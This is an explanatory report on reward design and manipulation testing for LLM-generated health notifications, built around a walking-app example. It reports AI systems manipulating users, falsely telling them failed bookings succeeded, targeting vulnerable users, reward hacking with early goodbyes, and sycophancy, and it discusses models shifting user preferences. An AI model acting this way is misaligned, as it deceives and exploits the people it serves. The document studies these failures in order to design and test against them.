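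The most direct test of personalisation is to switch some users' messages partway through. On day 30, the team could randomly move half of the users with personalised messages to generic ones of similar length and quality. If each personalised message works on its own, their step counts should drop within a day or two to the level of people who had generic messages all along. If personalisation works by building a relationship, as Hofer and colleagues suspect, the drop should be slow. Users switched from generic to personalised messages at the same point should catch up at once in the first case and only after weeks in the second.

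## Choosing what the system is rewarded for

An app that learns from its users repeatedly sends a message, records the response, turns the response into a reward, and updates its estimates so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely next time. This loop can produce manipulation that nobody intended. If messages that induce guilt raise the measure that the developers chose as the reward, the system will send more of them, even if the developers never wrote a rule about guilt and have not noticed that some messages use it.

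### The learning loop in PEARL

PEARL, Google's trial of daily nudges for Fitbit users, used this loop with real people. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after a nudge, as a share of their usual number. Lee and colleagues based the usual number on the 30 days before the study.

Dividing by each person's usual step count puts people on a common scale, but it also makes the same increase worth more in someone who walks less. The software gets a reward of 0.2 when someone who usually walks 2,500 steps walks an extra 500, and about 0.07 when someone who usually walks 7,500 does. Since it learned from everyone's data together, nudges that got the least active people to walk more counted more heavily. That is probably desirable in a health app, but developers who copy the formula should know they are making this choice.

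In the weekly retraining, there were few results for combinations of theme and time that the old version had rarely sent, so the software gave a result more weight if the new version would send that combination more often than the old one had. This correction, called importance sampling, stops a nudge from looking good merely because the system has sent it a lot. Before releasing each new version, the researchers checked it on data they had held back.

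PEARL used a rule called epsilon-greedy to try out messages other than its current best guess. Lee and colleagues define the rule as following the best guess with probability 1 − ε and picking one of the 12 combinations at random with probability ε. They then write that a lower ε leads to more exploration, which contradicts this definition, and report setting ε at 0.7 or 0.8. The remark and both values already appear in the preprint by Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*. Under the definition, PEARL would have picked at random 70% or 80% of the time. If ε is instead the probability of following the best guess, as the remark suggests, it would have picked at random only 30% or 20% of the time.

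| | ε is the chance of a random pick | ε is the chance of following the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random picks | 70–80% | 20–30% |
| Chance of sending the favoured combination | 27–36% | 73–82% |

The results do not show which is right. The learning group received only slightly more nudges about ability than the random group. A mostly random system would produce that pattern, but so would a system whose top-rated nudge differed from person to person. If the definition is correct as printed, PEARL tested a system that chose at random on most days, and a system that used its predictions more often might have done better or worse. Random picks also limit how heavily a system can favour one kind of message. Anyone copying the design should state in words how likely a random pick is.

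### Whose interest each reward tracks

PEARL's reward is close to what its users wanted, which was to walk more. Many apps have other numbers that are easier to collect.

| Reward | When the app has it | Whose interest it mainly tracks | How a bad message can score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the next 24 hours | The next day | The user's, if she wants to walk more | Pressure that works today and drives her away later |
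| Helpfulness rating | Within minutes | The user's, as she sees it at that moment | Flattery, or permission to skip the walk |
| Notification opens | Within hours | The company's | Alarm, or wording that hides the point |
| Time in the app | The same day | The company's | Content that keeps her reading on the sofa |
| Subscription renewal | After a month or a year | The company's, and the user's if she renews because the app helps | Making her afraid to stop |

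In the five-way field study by Hofer and colleagues, the bandits learned only from helpfulness ratings. People rated loss-framed messages lowest, so a system with this reward would tend to drop them. This would spare users needless frightening messages, but it would also withhold a true warning that somebody needed. Ratings can also be scarce. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a recommender system, not an LLM, that sent 1.12 million health nudges over 12 weeks. People rated 11.7% of the nudges they opened as useful and 1.9% as not useful, which left about 86% with no rating for the system to learn from.

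Opens are much more plentiful, and companies have had some success in increasing them. Agrawal, whose survey mostly covers shopping, food delivery and social media, reports that LLM-written notifications got 8% to 14.5% more clicks than fixed templates. The gain was only 1% to 2.5% over templates that already filled in personal details. These figures come from different systems and comparisons, and better timing or targeting may explain some of the gain. A test at the delivery company DoorDash changed only the wording, and engagement rose by 1.8%.

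One online shop in the survey let its system choose whether messages emphasised urgency, value, social proof or novelty, based on users' past responses. Clicks rose by 12.5% and purchases by 8.3%, mostly among people who had ignored generic messages. Those people may have received something more relevant, or the system may have found the kind of pressure that worked on them. The click figures are not enough to tell which happened, and Agrawal points out that manipulative framing can produce high click rates.

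In *NudgeRank*, people opened 13.1% of nudges, compared with about 4% for earlier systems. In one group, people who received nudges walked 179 more steps a day than those who did not, and in another they walked 73 more. People who opened more nudges tended to walk more, but more motivated people probably do both, so these figures don't show that training a system to get more nudges opened would also make people walk more.

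### How a guilt message wins

Suppose the walking app can write to Ines in two styles. A plain message reads "Dry until six. Fifteen minutes after lunch?" A guilt message reads "You let yourself down yesterday. Don't do it again." The figures in this table are invented.

| | Plain | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who open the message | 10% | 16% |
| Steps it adds over the next day | 80 | 90 |
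| Recipients who then switch notifications off | 0.2% | 1% |
| Users still receiving messages after 60 | 89% | 55% |
| Steps gained per starting user at that point | 71 | 49 |

A system rewarded for opens or for steps over the next day will choose guilt messages, because each one scores higher than a plain message on both measures. But some people leave at every message, 0.2% with the plain style and 1% with guilt. After 60 messages, 89% of people remain with the plain style (0.998⁶⁰) and 55% with guilt (0.99⁶⁰). The last row of the table is these shares multiplied by the next-day steps, which are 80 for the plain style and 90 for guilt.

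The company could easily miss this. If its dashboard shows only people who still receive messages, guilt messages lead plain ones by 90 steps to 80 every day. If it counts everyone who started, the plain style moves ahead on daily steps after about 15 messages, but its running total does not overtake guilt's until the 32nd. A company that ran a four-week trial and added up all the steps gained would therefore still choose guilt.

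The example assumes that people gain nothing once they switch messages off, and that those who leave were benefiting as much as those who stay. If guilt mainly drives away people the messages never helped, the loss is smaller, but the company still loses the chance to find something that would help them.

The choice of reward also affects how fast the system learns. A team needs about 500 messages of each style to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart by open rates, and about 1,500 of each to do so by opt-outs. It needs about 1.4 million of each to do so by steps, because a person's daily count varies by about 3,000 and the styles differ by only 10. A small company would therefore get a clear result from opens within days but would not get one from steps within a year, which makes opens a tempting reward even for a team that wants people to walk more.

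### What happened when developers trained models on user feedback

A bandit can only choose among the styles it is given, but an LLM trained on users' responses can develop new ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training. Other language models simulated the users and gave a chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political discussions. The chatbot behaved almost entirely well at the start, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

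The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users gullible and likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while treating everyone else properly. The chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not change.

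The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In the booking setting, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

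This experiment used small models by today's standards, and the researchers had set up its simulated users to reward bad behaviour. It shows that training can produce targeted manipulation if some users respond this way, but it doesn't measure how many real people do. An app that reads daily notes like Ines's would have plenty of information for learning which users give in to guilt.

Later cases involved real users, but of chatbots rather than notifications. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn "love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They first trained a separate reward model to predict how likely a reply was to get the reaction, then trained the chatbot on a weighted mix of this prediction, helpfulness and safety. They compared the versions in a live test with at least a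 million prompts each.

| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a love reaction when they are finishing a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to earn one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, for example with "bye, sending love!", and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was supposed to measure. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's actual reactions. But none of those versions had been trained to score well on it, so the test could not show what would happen once one was.

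In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to this behaviour by weakening the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user data and released it.

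*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its chat characters over 15 versions, with engagement as the explicit goal. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests. At version 12, a reward model scored the new replies higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but users' engagement fell. The replies had filled up with emojis, and the team had to change its annotator instructions and training data. It relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences because it found user reactions too noisy. It used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or reply only to help select training examples.

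By contrast, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues that feedback from real users reduces reward hacking because it reflects their preferences directly. Training on this feedback increased time in the app by 0.30%, compared with 0.27% when training used a reward model.

The disagreement is partly about which error to worry about. A reward model can mispredict what users will do, as Meta's did at version 12, and real feedback corrects that. But users can also respond to messages that don't serve them. Love reactions did rise by 28%, but the answers also became less helpful. In the same way, real clicks on a guilt message don't show what is in Ines's interests any better than predicted clicks do.

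These later cases show models shifting towards whatever behaviour earned approval. They do not show models targeting susceptible people, which Williams and colleagues produced in simulation, so it is still unknown whether this happens in real products.

### Making users easier to satisfy

So far, Ines's preferences have stayed the same while the system learned to serve or exploit them. But a system can also increase its reward by changing what she wants. If it is rewarded for her ratings, it can raise them by writing better messages, or by persuading her that 4,000 steps a day is plenty, so that she will be pleased with messages that set easy goals.

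Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem mathematically. An ordinary learning system adds up rewards as if one fixed set of preferences had produced them all. In practice, each reward reflects the person's state of mind at that moment, θₜ, so the system maximises

R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

where R(θₜ) is how the person judges the system's action at time t. If an action today can change θ tomorrow, changing it may be the best way to raise the total.

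In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is zero after two rounds and positive after any more, so a system rewarded for the total over a longer period has an incentive to convert him, even if nothing in its design favours conspiracy theories.

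Judging everything by the person's original preferences does not solve the problem. If Bob had been a believer at the start, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. In Ines's case, the system would hold her to the goal she set in her first week, even after she had good reason to change it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and each either permits some objectionable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

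The mathematics also can't show which changes are bad. Some people who used Bloom's LLM coach became more forgiving of missed days. This may help a perfectionist, or it may be a lowered standard that makes the coach easier to like. To find out which, someone has to ask users whether they endorse the change, preferably asking some of them before it happens.

A bandit like PEARL's has less incentive to change users' preferences, because its reward for each nudge covers only the next 24 hours. If today's nudge makes Ines easier to influence next week, it gets no credit for that. Such a system can still change her by accident, and its reward doesn't count any harm that appears later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a short horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others, and that a long enough horizon creates such incentives under fairly weak conditions.

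### What each remedy costs

**Delayed outcomes.** The most obvious remedy is to reward the system for later outcomes, such as steps on day 60 for everyone who started, including those who switched messages off. In the example, this would favour the plain style. But the system then gets only one result per person every two months, and has to work out which of 60 messages produced it. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, were much harder to predict from individual replies. Waiting also makes trials long and expensive. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks each, only about 75 of whom will get messages personalised by a learning system.

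A deadline can also reward the system for manipulating users near the end. If the system maximises total steps over exactly 60 days, its highest-scoring strategy is to send plain messages for the first 45 days and guilt-inducing ones for the last 15, because it gets no reward for steps after day 60 and so loses little if a user quits late. A team that uses a deadline should therefore also measure how many people are still walking, and still willing to receive messages, some time after it.

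A quicker method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a user switches messages off. In the example, a guilt message adds 10 more steps than a plain one but raises the opt-out rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 10 / 0.008, or 1,250 steps, for the plain style to earn the higher reward. That is not excessive, because an opt-out on day 1 loses about 4,500 steps that plain messages would have added over the rest of the series.

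The penalty misses people who stop reading but never change their settings. It can also reward a different kind of manipulation, because a message like "Switch me off and you'll be back where you started" might prevent opt-outs. The team has to treat messages that discourage people from leaving as a separate problem, since a larger penalty would increase the system's incentive to send them.

**Goals that users set.** Developers can also let users decide what counts as success. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, designed a bandit that learns from everyone how messages affect steps but scores the result by each person's own wishes:

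reward = w₁ × (progress towards her goal) + w₂ × (how well the messages suit her)

The weights add up to 1, and either Ines or the designer sets them. Suppose Ines wants 6,000 steps a day and few interruptions. Once she has passed 6,000, another message adds nothing to the first term and lowers the second, so the app doesn't send one. A system rewarded for steps alone would keep sending her messages. In a simulation with 20 active users, sending a message every time produced more steps but a lower reward than sending one only when users were below their goals.

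Mandyam and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In one, based on data from a large study of gym members, it matched people's preferences much better than the other methods did, without reducing gym visits. But even random choice produced about as many visits, so there were few visits to lose. The method also needs numerical goals, but people say things like "I want to feel healthier in my body." Their goals also change, and a system that talks to users every day could influence which goals they set.

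One version of that simulation gave each person's preferences a starting weight, higher for people less willing to follow an AI's advice, and reduced it to zero over four weeks. This was meant to build trust early and concentrate on gym visits later. A real app that did this would gain people's trust by respecting their wishes, then gradually stop doing so. Users would at least have to know this when they agreed to use it.

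Designers can set **fixed limits on techniques**. If guilt is not among the options, no reward can lead the system to select it. PEARL worked roughly this way, since its system could choose only from messages that experts had approved. The drawbacks are losing whatever the forbidden technique would have added, here 10 steps per message in the short run, and having to decide what to forbid. A limit also excludes only what its definition covers. An LLM told to use gain framing could still write "Imagine not having to feel ashamed tonight," and the bandit would credit any success to gain framing. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot stopped lying but began discouraging people instead.

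A large enough gain can outweigh any penalty, but not a limit. Han and colleagues similarly suggest changing their method to count love reactions only when a reply is already helpful enough, instead of adding the two scores together. The safest arrangement for the walking app is to forbid messages that use guilt, invented facts or threats about leaving, then reward the system for progress towards the user's own goal and penalise it for opt-outs. The team should judge the whole system by how everyone who started is doing months later, even if it can't use that measure for daily learning.

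### LLMs that do not learn from responses

A team can avoid this learning loop by using an LLM that writes each message without a record of how users responded to earlier ones. The model may still have a slant, as in Hofer and colleagues' study, where the LLM usually chose gain framing, but Ines's reactions will not strengthen it.

Other feedback loops can remain. If the prompt includes past messages and Ines's ratings of them, the model can imitate what she liked without retraining. The company may also test several prompts, keep the one with the highest open rate and repeat this every month. Its staff are then doing the work of a bandit algorithm, and they can likewise end up selecting messages that make users feel guilty.

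The third loop runs at the company that supplies the model. ChatGPT's sycophantic update came from training on feedback from its users in general, and an app built on such a model could suddenly become sycophantic too, without any change to its own code. The app's developers don't control that reward, so they need to compare the app's messages before and after each change of model.

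## Testing for manipulation before release

An LLM may still use guilt, invented facts or threats about leaving even when these are forbidden, so a team has to test the system before it sends anything to users. The table lists four kinds of test in the order a team would normally run them, cheapest first.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | How often a model uses manipulative wording in standard situations | Whether it does so in this app, and whether the wording affects anyone |
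| Expert testing | Kinds of failure the team had not thought of | How often they happen |
| Experiments with people | Whether beliefs and choices change | What weeks of messages would do |
| Series tests | Slants that build up over many messages | How real users would respond |

### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark puts a model through a fixed set of situations and scores its replies. Akbulut and colleagues describe two from 2025. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and tactics for keeping users engaged. PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses to persuade people unethically and how much outside pressure changes its behaviour.

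A newer benchmark, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ran 13 more recent models through 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user. An LLM judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest averages, each above 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 was among the most capable models tested but scored lower than those four, so more capable models are not always more manipulative. Flattering feedback was one of the most common strategies, while flat denial of facts never occurred. A filter that checks only for blatant lies would therefore miss most of the manipulation.

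Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested a situation closer to the walking app, in which a company gives its assistant a goal that the customer can't see. They asked each model up to 20 times which of two options it would recommend, kept the cases where it clearly preferred one, and then told it to promote the other. In each test, the customer either mentioned a difficulty, such as being very short of money, or said the opposite.

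Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. The Gemini models promoted it in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when told to, while GPT-6.1-sol never did so in more than 2.1%. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31.3% but was less likely to exploit customers' money worries. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

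A team can copy this design. Suppose the walking app's team writes two versions of Ines's notes, identical except that one says she feels very anxious and the other says she feels calm. The team generates messages from each version, with and without the instruction to get her walking, then counts those that use her state of mind to pressure her. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Told to get her walking | No such instruction | Difference |
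|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious Ines | 14% | 4% | 10 points |
| Calm Ines | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

The goal makes pressure more common for both versions, but the increase is 8 points larger for the anxious one. This difference estimates how much the system targets anxiety. On the same measure, the newest Gemini model in Jiang and colleagues' study scored 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money worries. The walking app might score lower because the models in that study had to argue against their own advice, while most models would recommend a walk anyway.

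A good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in tasks including bargaining, debating and selling. The average correlation between the models' rankings in different tasks was 0.055, close to zero. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, each ranking is rough, but the result is good reason for a team to test its model on the app's own messages.

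In the sales task, how often the model misled buyers depended mainly on the product. A misleading answer was more useful for making a sale when an honest one would lose it. The equivalent in the walking app is a day when the truth is discouraging, for example when Ines's steps have fallen for three weeks or most people who started with her have given up. The team should test many such cases, because that is when an invented claim would most help the system meet its goal.

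Automated scoring is also unreliable. When Jiang and colleagues asked LLMs to pick out replies that exploited a customer's situation, they were right at most 62% of the time on average (guessing would have scored 50%). Smaller models trained on labelled examples reached 79%, or 83% if they also saw the customer's message. They missed more cases when the customer really was vulnerable, possibly because sympathy and exploitation use many of the same words.

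Even a detector with 83% accuracy will raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 messages exploit the user's situation, and the detector is right 83% of the time about both these and the acceptable messages. It will flag about 42 of the 50, along with about 1,690 acceptable messages, so only about one flag in 40 will be correct. The detector can still reduce the number of messages that people have to read, but it isn't accurate enough to identify the manipulative ones by itself.

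### Asking experts to find failures

A benchmark tests only for failures its designers thought of. In red-teaming, experts look for other failures, usually by trying to make the system misbehave. Jörke and colleagues did a version of this for Bloom, the exercise app with an LLM coach. They recruited a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology, a project manager who had red-teamed mental health products, a former health coach and someone who had trained coaches for clinical trials. In interviews, these experts commented on a draft list of harms and described risky situations they had dealt with. The paper does not describe them trying to make the coach misbehave.

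The final list had five categories: bodily harm and overexertion, body image and eating disorders, mental health, negative mindsets, and inaccurate or out-of-scope advice. None of them is manipulation. The closest is negative mindsets, which covers users who motivate themselves through guilt or low self-worth. Under this category, the coach should not endorse such motivation, but the category doesn't directly cover a coach that causes the guilt. A false claim about other users might count as inaccurate advice, but a true message that exploits anxiety could pass all five filters.

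The researchers then built a dataset of 600 chat exchanges, half safe and half harmful. They wrote 100 themselves as examples for the filters. To tune the filters, they selected another 400 from an LLM's drafts and rewrote most of them. Ten outside researchers wrote the last 100 to test the filters. They mislabelled seven harmful replies as safe, so the table uses the corrected labels.

| Category | Harmful replies caught | Share of flagged replies that were harmful |
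|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | 91% | 95% |
| Body image | 99% | 100% |
| Mental health | 86% | 100% |
| Negative mindsets | 100% | 100% |
| Inaccurate advice | 100% | 100% |
| All five filters together | 97% | 90% |

Each category had only 20 test examples, so a single error changes its figures a lot. The combined filters catch more because one filter can flag a reply that another misses, but their false alarms also add up. A rough calculation from these figures suggests they flagged about one safe reply in seven. False alarms matter less in Bloom than in an app that blocks flagged replies, because Bloom rewrites them instead.

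The filters still judged 0.18% of the harmful test replies to be harmful after they were rewritten. But the same filters had originally flagged the replies, so if they miss some kind of harm, a rewritten reply can still contain it and pass. People who haven't seen the filters' verdicts should read a sample of the rewrites.

The walking app needs its own category for manipulation, and the experts testing it need a different method. They can't argue with a system that only sends notifications, but they can write the notes and set the moods, ratings and step counts that it reads. One expert might write that her father died on Tuesday, another that her knee hurts but she hates missing a day, and a third that she only exercises when someone shames her. Any bad messages they find this way are problems to fix, but the number found doesn't show how common such messages are, because the experts chose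 the hardest cases they could think of.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

To find out whether manipulative messages affect anyone, researchers have to show them to people. In nine studies published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with separate studies of public policy, finance and health. They randomly assigned participants to three conditions:

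- With explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency.
- With non-explicit steering, it had the same kind of goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- In the control condition, people read a set of cards that favoured one side and didn't talk to the model.

In the health studies, people chose between two fictional supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for most users but left 30% of them groggy, while the other was slower and had few side effects. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100, then read the cards or exchanged at least five messages with the model, and rated it again. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement and ask to consult a health adviser. The percentages below come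 from the published counts.

| Health studies | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked to consult an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up money for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The first row covers people who had no preference or already leaned towards the promoted supplement, and the second covers those who leaned the other way. Only with instructions to manipulate did the model change more minds than the cards. Without those instructions, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference. Neither version had a detectable effect on spending. In the finance studies, by contrast, 65% of people switched to the promoted investment when the model had instructions to manipulate and 62% when it did not, compared with 35% of those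 shown the cards.

This doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about health. The model was compared with health cards that were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they appeared to contain reviews by other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Because the cards were one-sided too, the studies can't show how much either the cards or the model influenced people compared with balanced information.

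Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health studies, those in India were less likely to strengthen their preference but more likely to spend money or ask for advice. These comparisons pooled the conditions, so they don't show whether manipulation works better in one country than another. Still, a team can't assume that results from the United States hold in India, or that measuring beliefs alone will show how people behave.

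### Why manipulative wording did not predict results

The experiments measured propensity (how often a model uses manipulative cues) and efficacy (how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after interacting with it). The researchers measured propensity only in the public policy studies, where an LLM judge checked every reply for eight kinds of cue. Participants in those studies could also agree to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus.

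| Public policy studies | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Explicit steering made manipulative cues more than three times as common, but the two versions of the model had nearly the same effect on people. None of the differences in effect was statistically significant.

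The simplest explanation is that ordinary one-sided argument caused most of the persuasion, and both versions of the model produced plenty of it. Some cues may also backfire. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those whose model maligned an opposing group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

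Errors by the judge could also hide a link. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult replies, experts' ratings agreed only slightly with the judge's (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and not at all with laypeople's.

Shen and colleagues also found that scores based on a chatbot's wording were only weakly related to its effect on people's beliefs. In their study, 1,035 people discussed an everyday question with a chatbot, which had a hidden incentive in some conditions, and rated a related belief before and after. The researchers then scored the conversations using methods from earlier work on detecting manipulation. PersuSafety's rating of overall persuasiveness had the highest correlation with the size of the belief change, at 0.137. All the other scores, including PersuSafety's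 check for unethical strategies, had correlations close to zero.

LLMs did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model's predictions were off by an average of about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

A team that can only screen text can still find process harm, such as a made-up statistic. But it can't conclude that messages with fewer manipulative cues influence people less, or that a message that passes the screen has no effect. If a new prompt cuts flagged messages from 3% to 1%, the messages have become more honest by that measure, but what they leave out may mislead users just as much as before.

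Efficacy is also harder to interpret in a walking app than in DeepMind's experiments, because the app is supposed to change behaviour. The team should therefore measure beliefs that the messages could distort. It could show 200 people a week's worth of messages and ask how many other users they think are meeting their goals, how much one missed walk matters, and whether they would walk on a sore knee. Comparing their answers with those of people who read plain activity summaries would show whether the messages mislead. This would cost far less than a trial that measures steps.

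### Testing a whole series

All these tests judge a single reply or conversation, while Ines gets 60 messages from a system that may change as it learns about her. A reviewer reading one message at a time would miss a slant like the one in the 35 accurate reminders that her steps had dipped. Repetition might also make manipulation more lasting, although Asif and colleagues' evidence for this is weak. A team can test for slants of this kind as follows:

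1. Create about 40 simulated users in matched pairs that differ in one respect, such as a high or low neuroticism score. Give each one 60 days of steps, moods and notes, with events such as an injury on day 20 or a bereavement on day 35. Step records from volunteers in an earlier trial are better than invented ones.
2. Run the complete system for each user, one day at a time, so that every message can depend on earlier ones. Sixty simulated days need only take a few hours.
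3. Make a few of the users respond more strongly to guilt, and check whether the system starts sending them more of it.
4. Plant known violations in some of the series, including slants that no single message reveals.
5. Have two reviewers read each series in order, alongside the data the app had. They note any false beliefs it would leave the user with, and compare the techniques used in the first 20 days with those in the last 20.
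6. Give the same messages to other reviewers one at a time and in random order. Problems that only the first group finds come from the series.

The third step shows whether the system would exploit a weakness if a user had one, so it doesn't depend on realistic users. Williams and colleagues' experiment with a few gullible users tested the same thing.

A team can estimate how many violations its reviewers miss by planting some in the series of messages they review. If the reviewers find 16 of 20 planted violations, they probably miss about a fifth of the real ones too, provided these are no harder to spot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a similar method for testing people. Its conversations lasted 13 or 15 turns and had five fixed points at which an LLM was supposed to manipulate the participant, each followed by a decision. The researchers added decisions with no manipulation beforehand,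 so that participants wouldn't learn to expect it before every choice. They also checked whether the LLM had produced the manipulation they asked for. A team should likewise include some series without violations, and check that the planted messages contain the intended violations before giving them to reviewers.

A series of sixty 25-word notifications is 1,500 words long, so a reviewer might need 20 minutes to read it and do the checks. Having two reviewers for each of 40 series would take about 27 hours of reviewer time, which is manageable.

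### What simulated users get wrong

Having an LLM play the users would save the team effort, but LLMs are too easily persuaded. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an LLM sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave another LLM the start of a conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared this with what the customer actually wrote.

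Customers who never bought anything showed resistance in 25.1% of the messages examined, but their simulated versions did so in only 13.5%. The simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely to be weighing up the offer (40.1% against 21.9%). Telling the LLM that the customer it was simulating could lose interest made the simulated customers less keen overall, but those who lost interest were often simulations of customers who had gone on to buy.

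This is a serious problem for the walking app, because guilt messages did worse than plain ones in the earlier example only by driving more users away. Simulated users who hardly ever leave would make the guilt messages look better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found a similar bias. The simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than people did. A bandit that learned from such feedback could rate nearly every message as effective.

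Simulated users may also respond to manipulation differently from people. In Yue and colleagues' benchmark, the more a model manipulated simulated users, the less they resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. DeepMind's human participants didn't show this pattern consistently. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since versions of GPT-4o both played the users and judged the conversations.

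The model being tested can also behave differently with simulated users than with real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Violation rates measured with simulated users could therefore be more than double those with real users.

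Adjusting the simulator can make it more accurate for some users and less accurate for others. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), researchers told simulated users to be less polite, and 11 of 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The simulation then matched Indian and Kenyan participants better but Nigerian participants worse.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes another problem with comparing two versions of an app on simulated users. The simulated users in the two groups may differ in traits that nobody specified, such as income or religion, so a comparison set up as an experiment can behave like an observational study. Writing detailed profiles in advance and using the same ones for both versions reduces this risk, though no profile can cover every trait.

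The team can check its simulator with Chen's method once it has data from a small pilot. The team gives the simulator data from a real user's first 20 days and compares the predicted response on day 21 with the user's actual response, looking separately at people who later quit. Until the simulator passes this check, the team should use simulated users to find bad messages, not to estimate how many people would act on a message.

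### How much 600 clean messages prove

Suppose the team checks 600 messages and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *p* and the messages are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.5%

A quick way to get the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of clean messages. A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but Ines gets 60 messages, and her chance of receiving at least one violation is

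1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

With 10,000 users, that would be about 2,600 people. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but 600 clean messages are too few to show this.

| Clean messages tested | Highest plausible violation rate | Chance of at least one in 60 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 18,000 | 0.017% | 1% |

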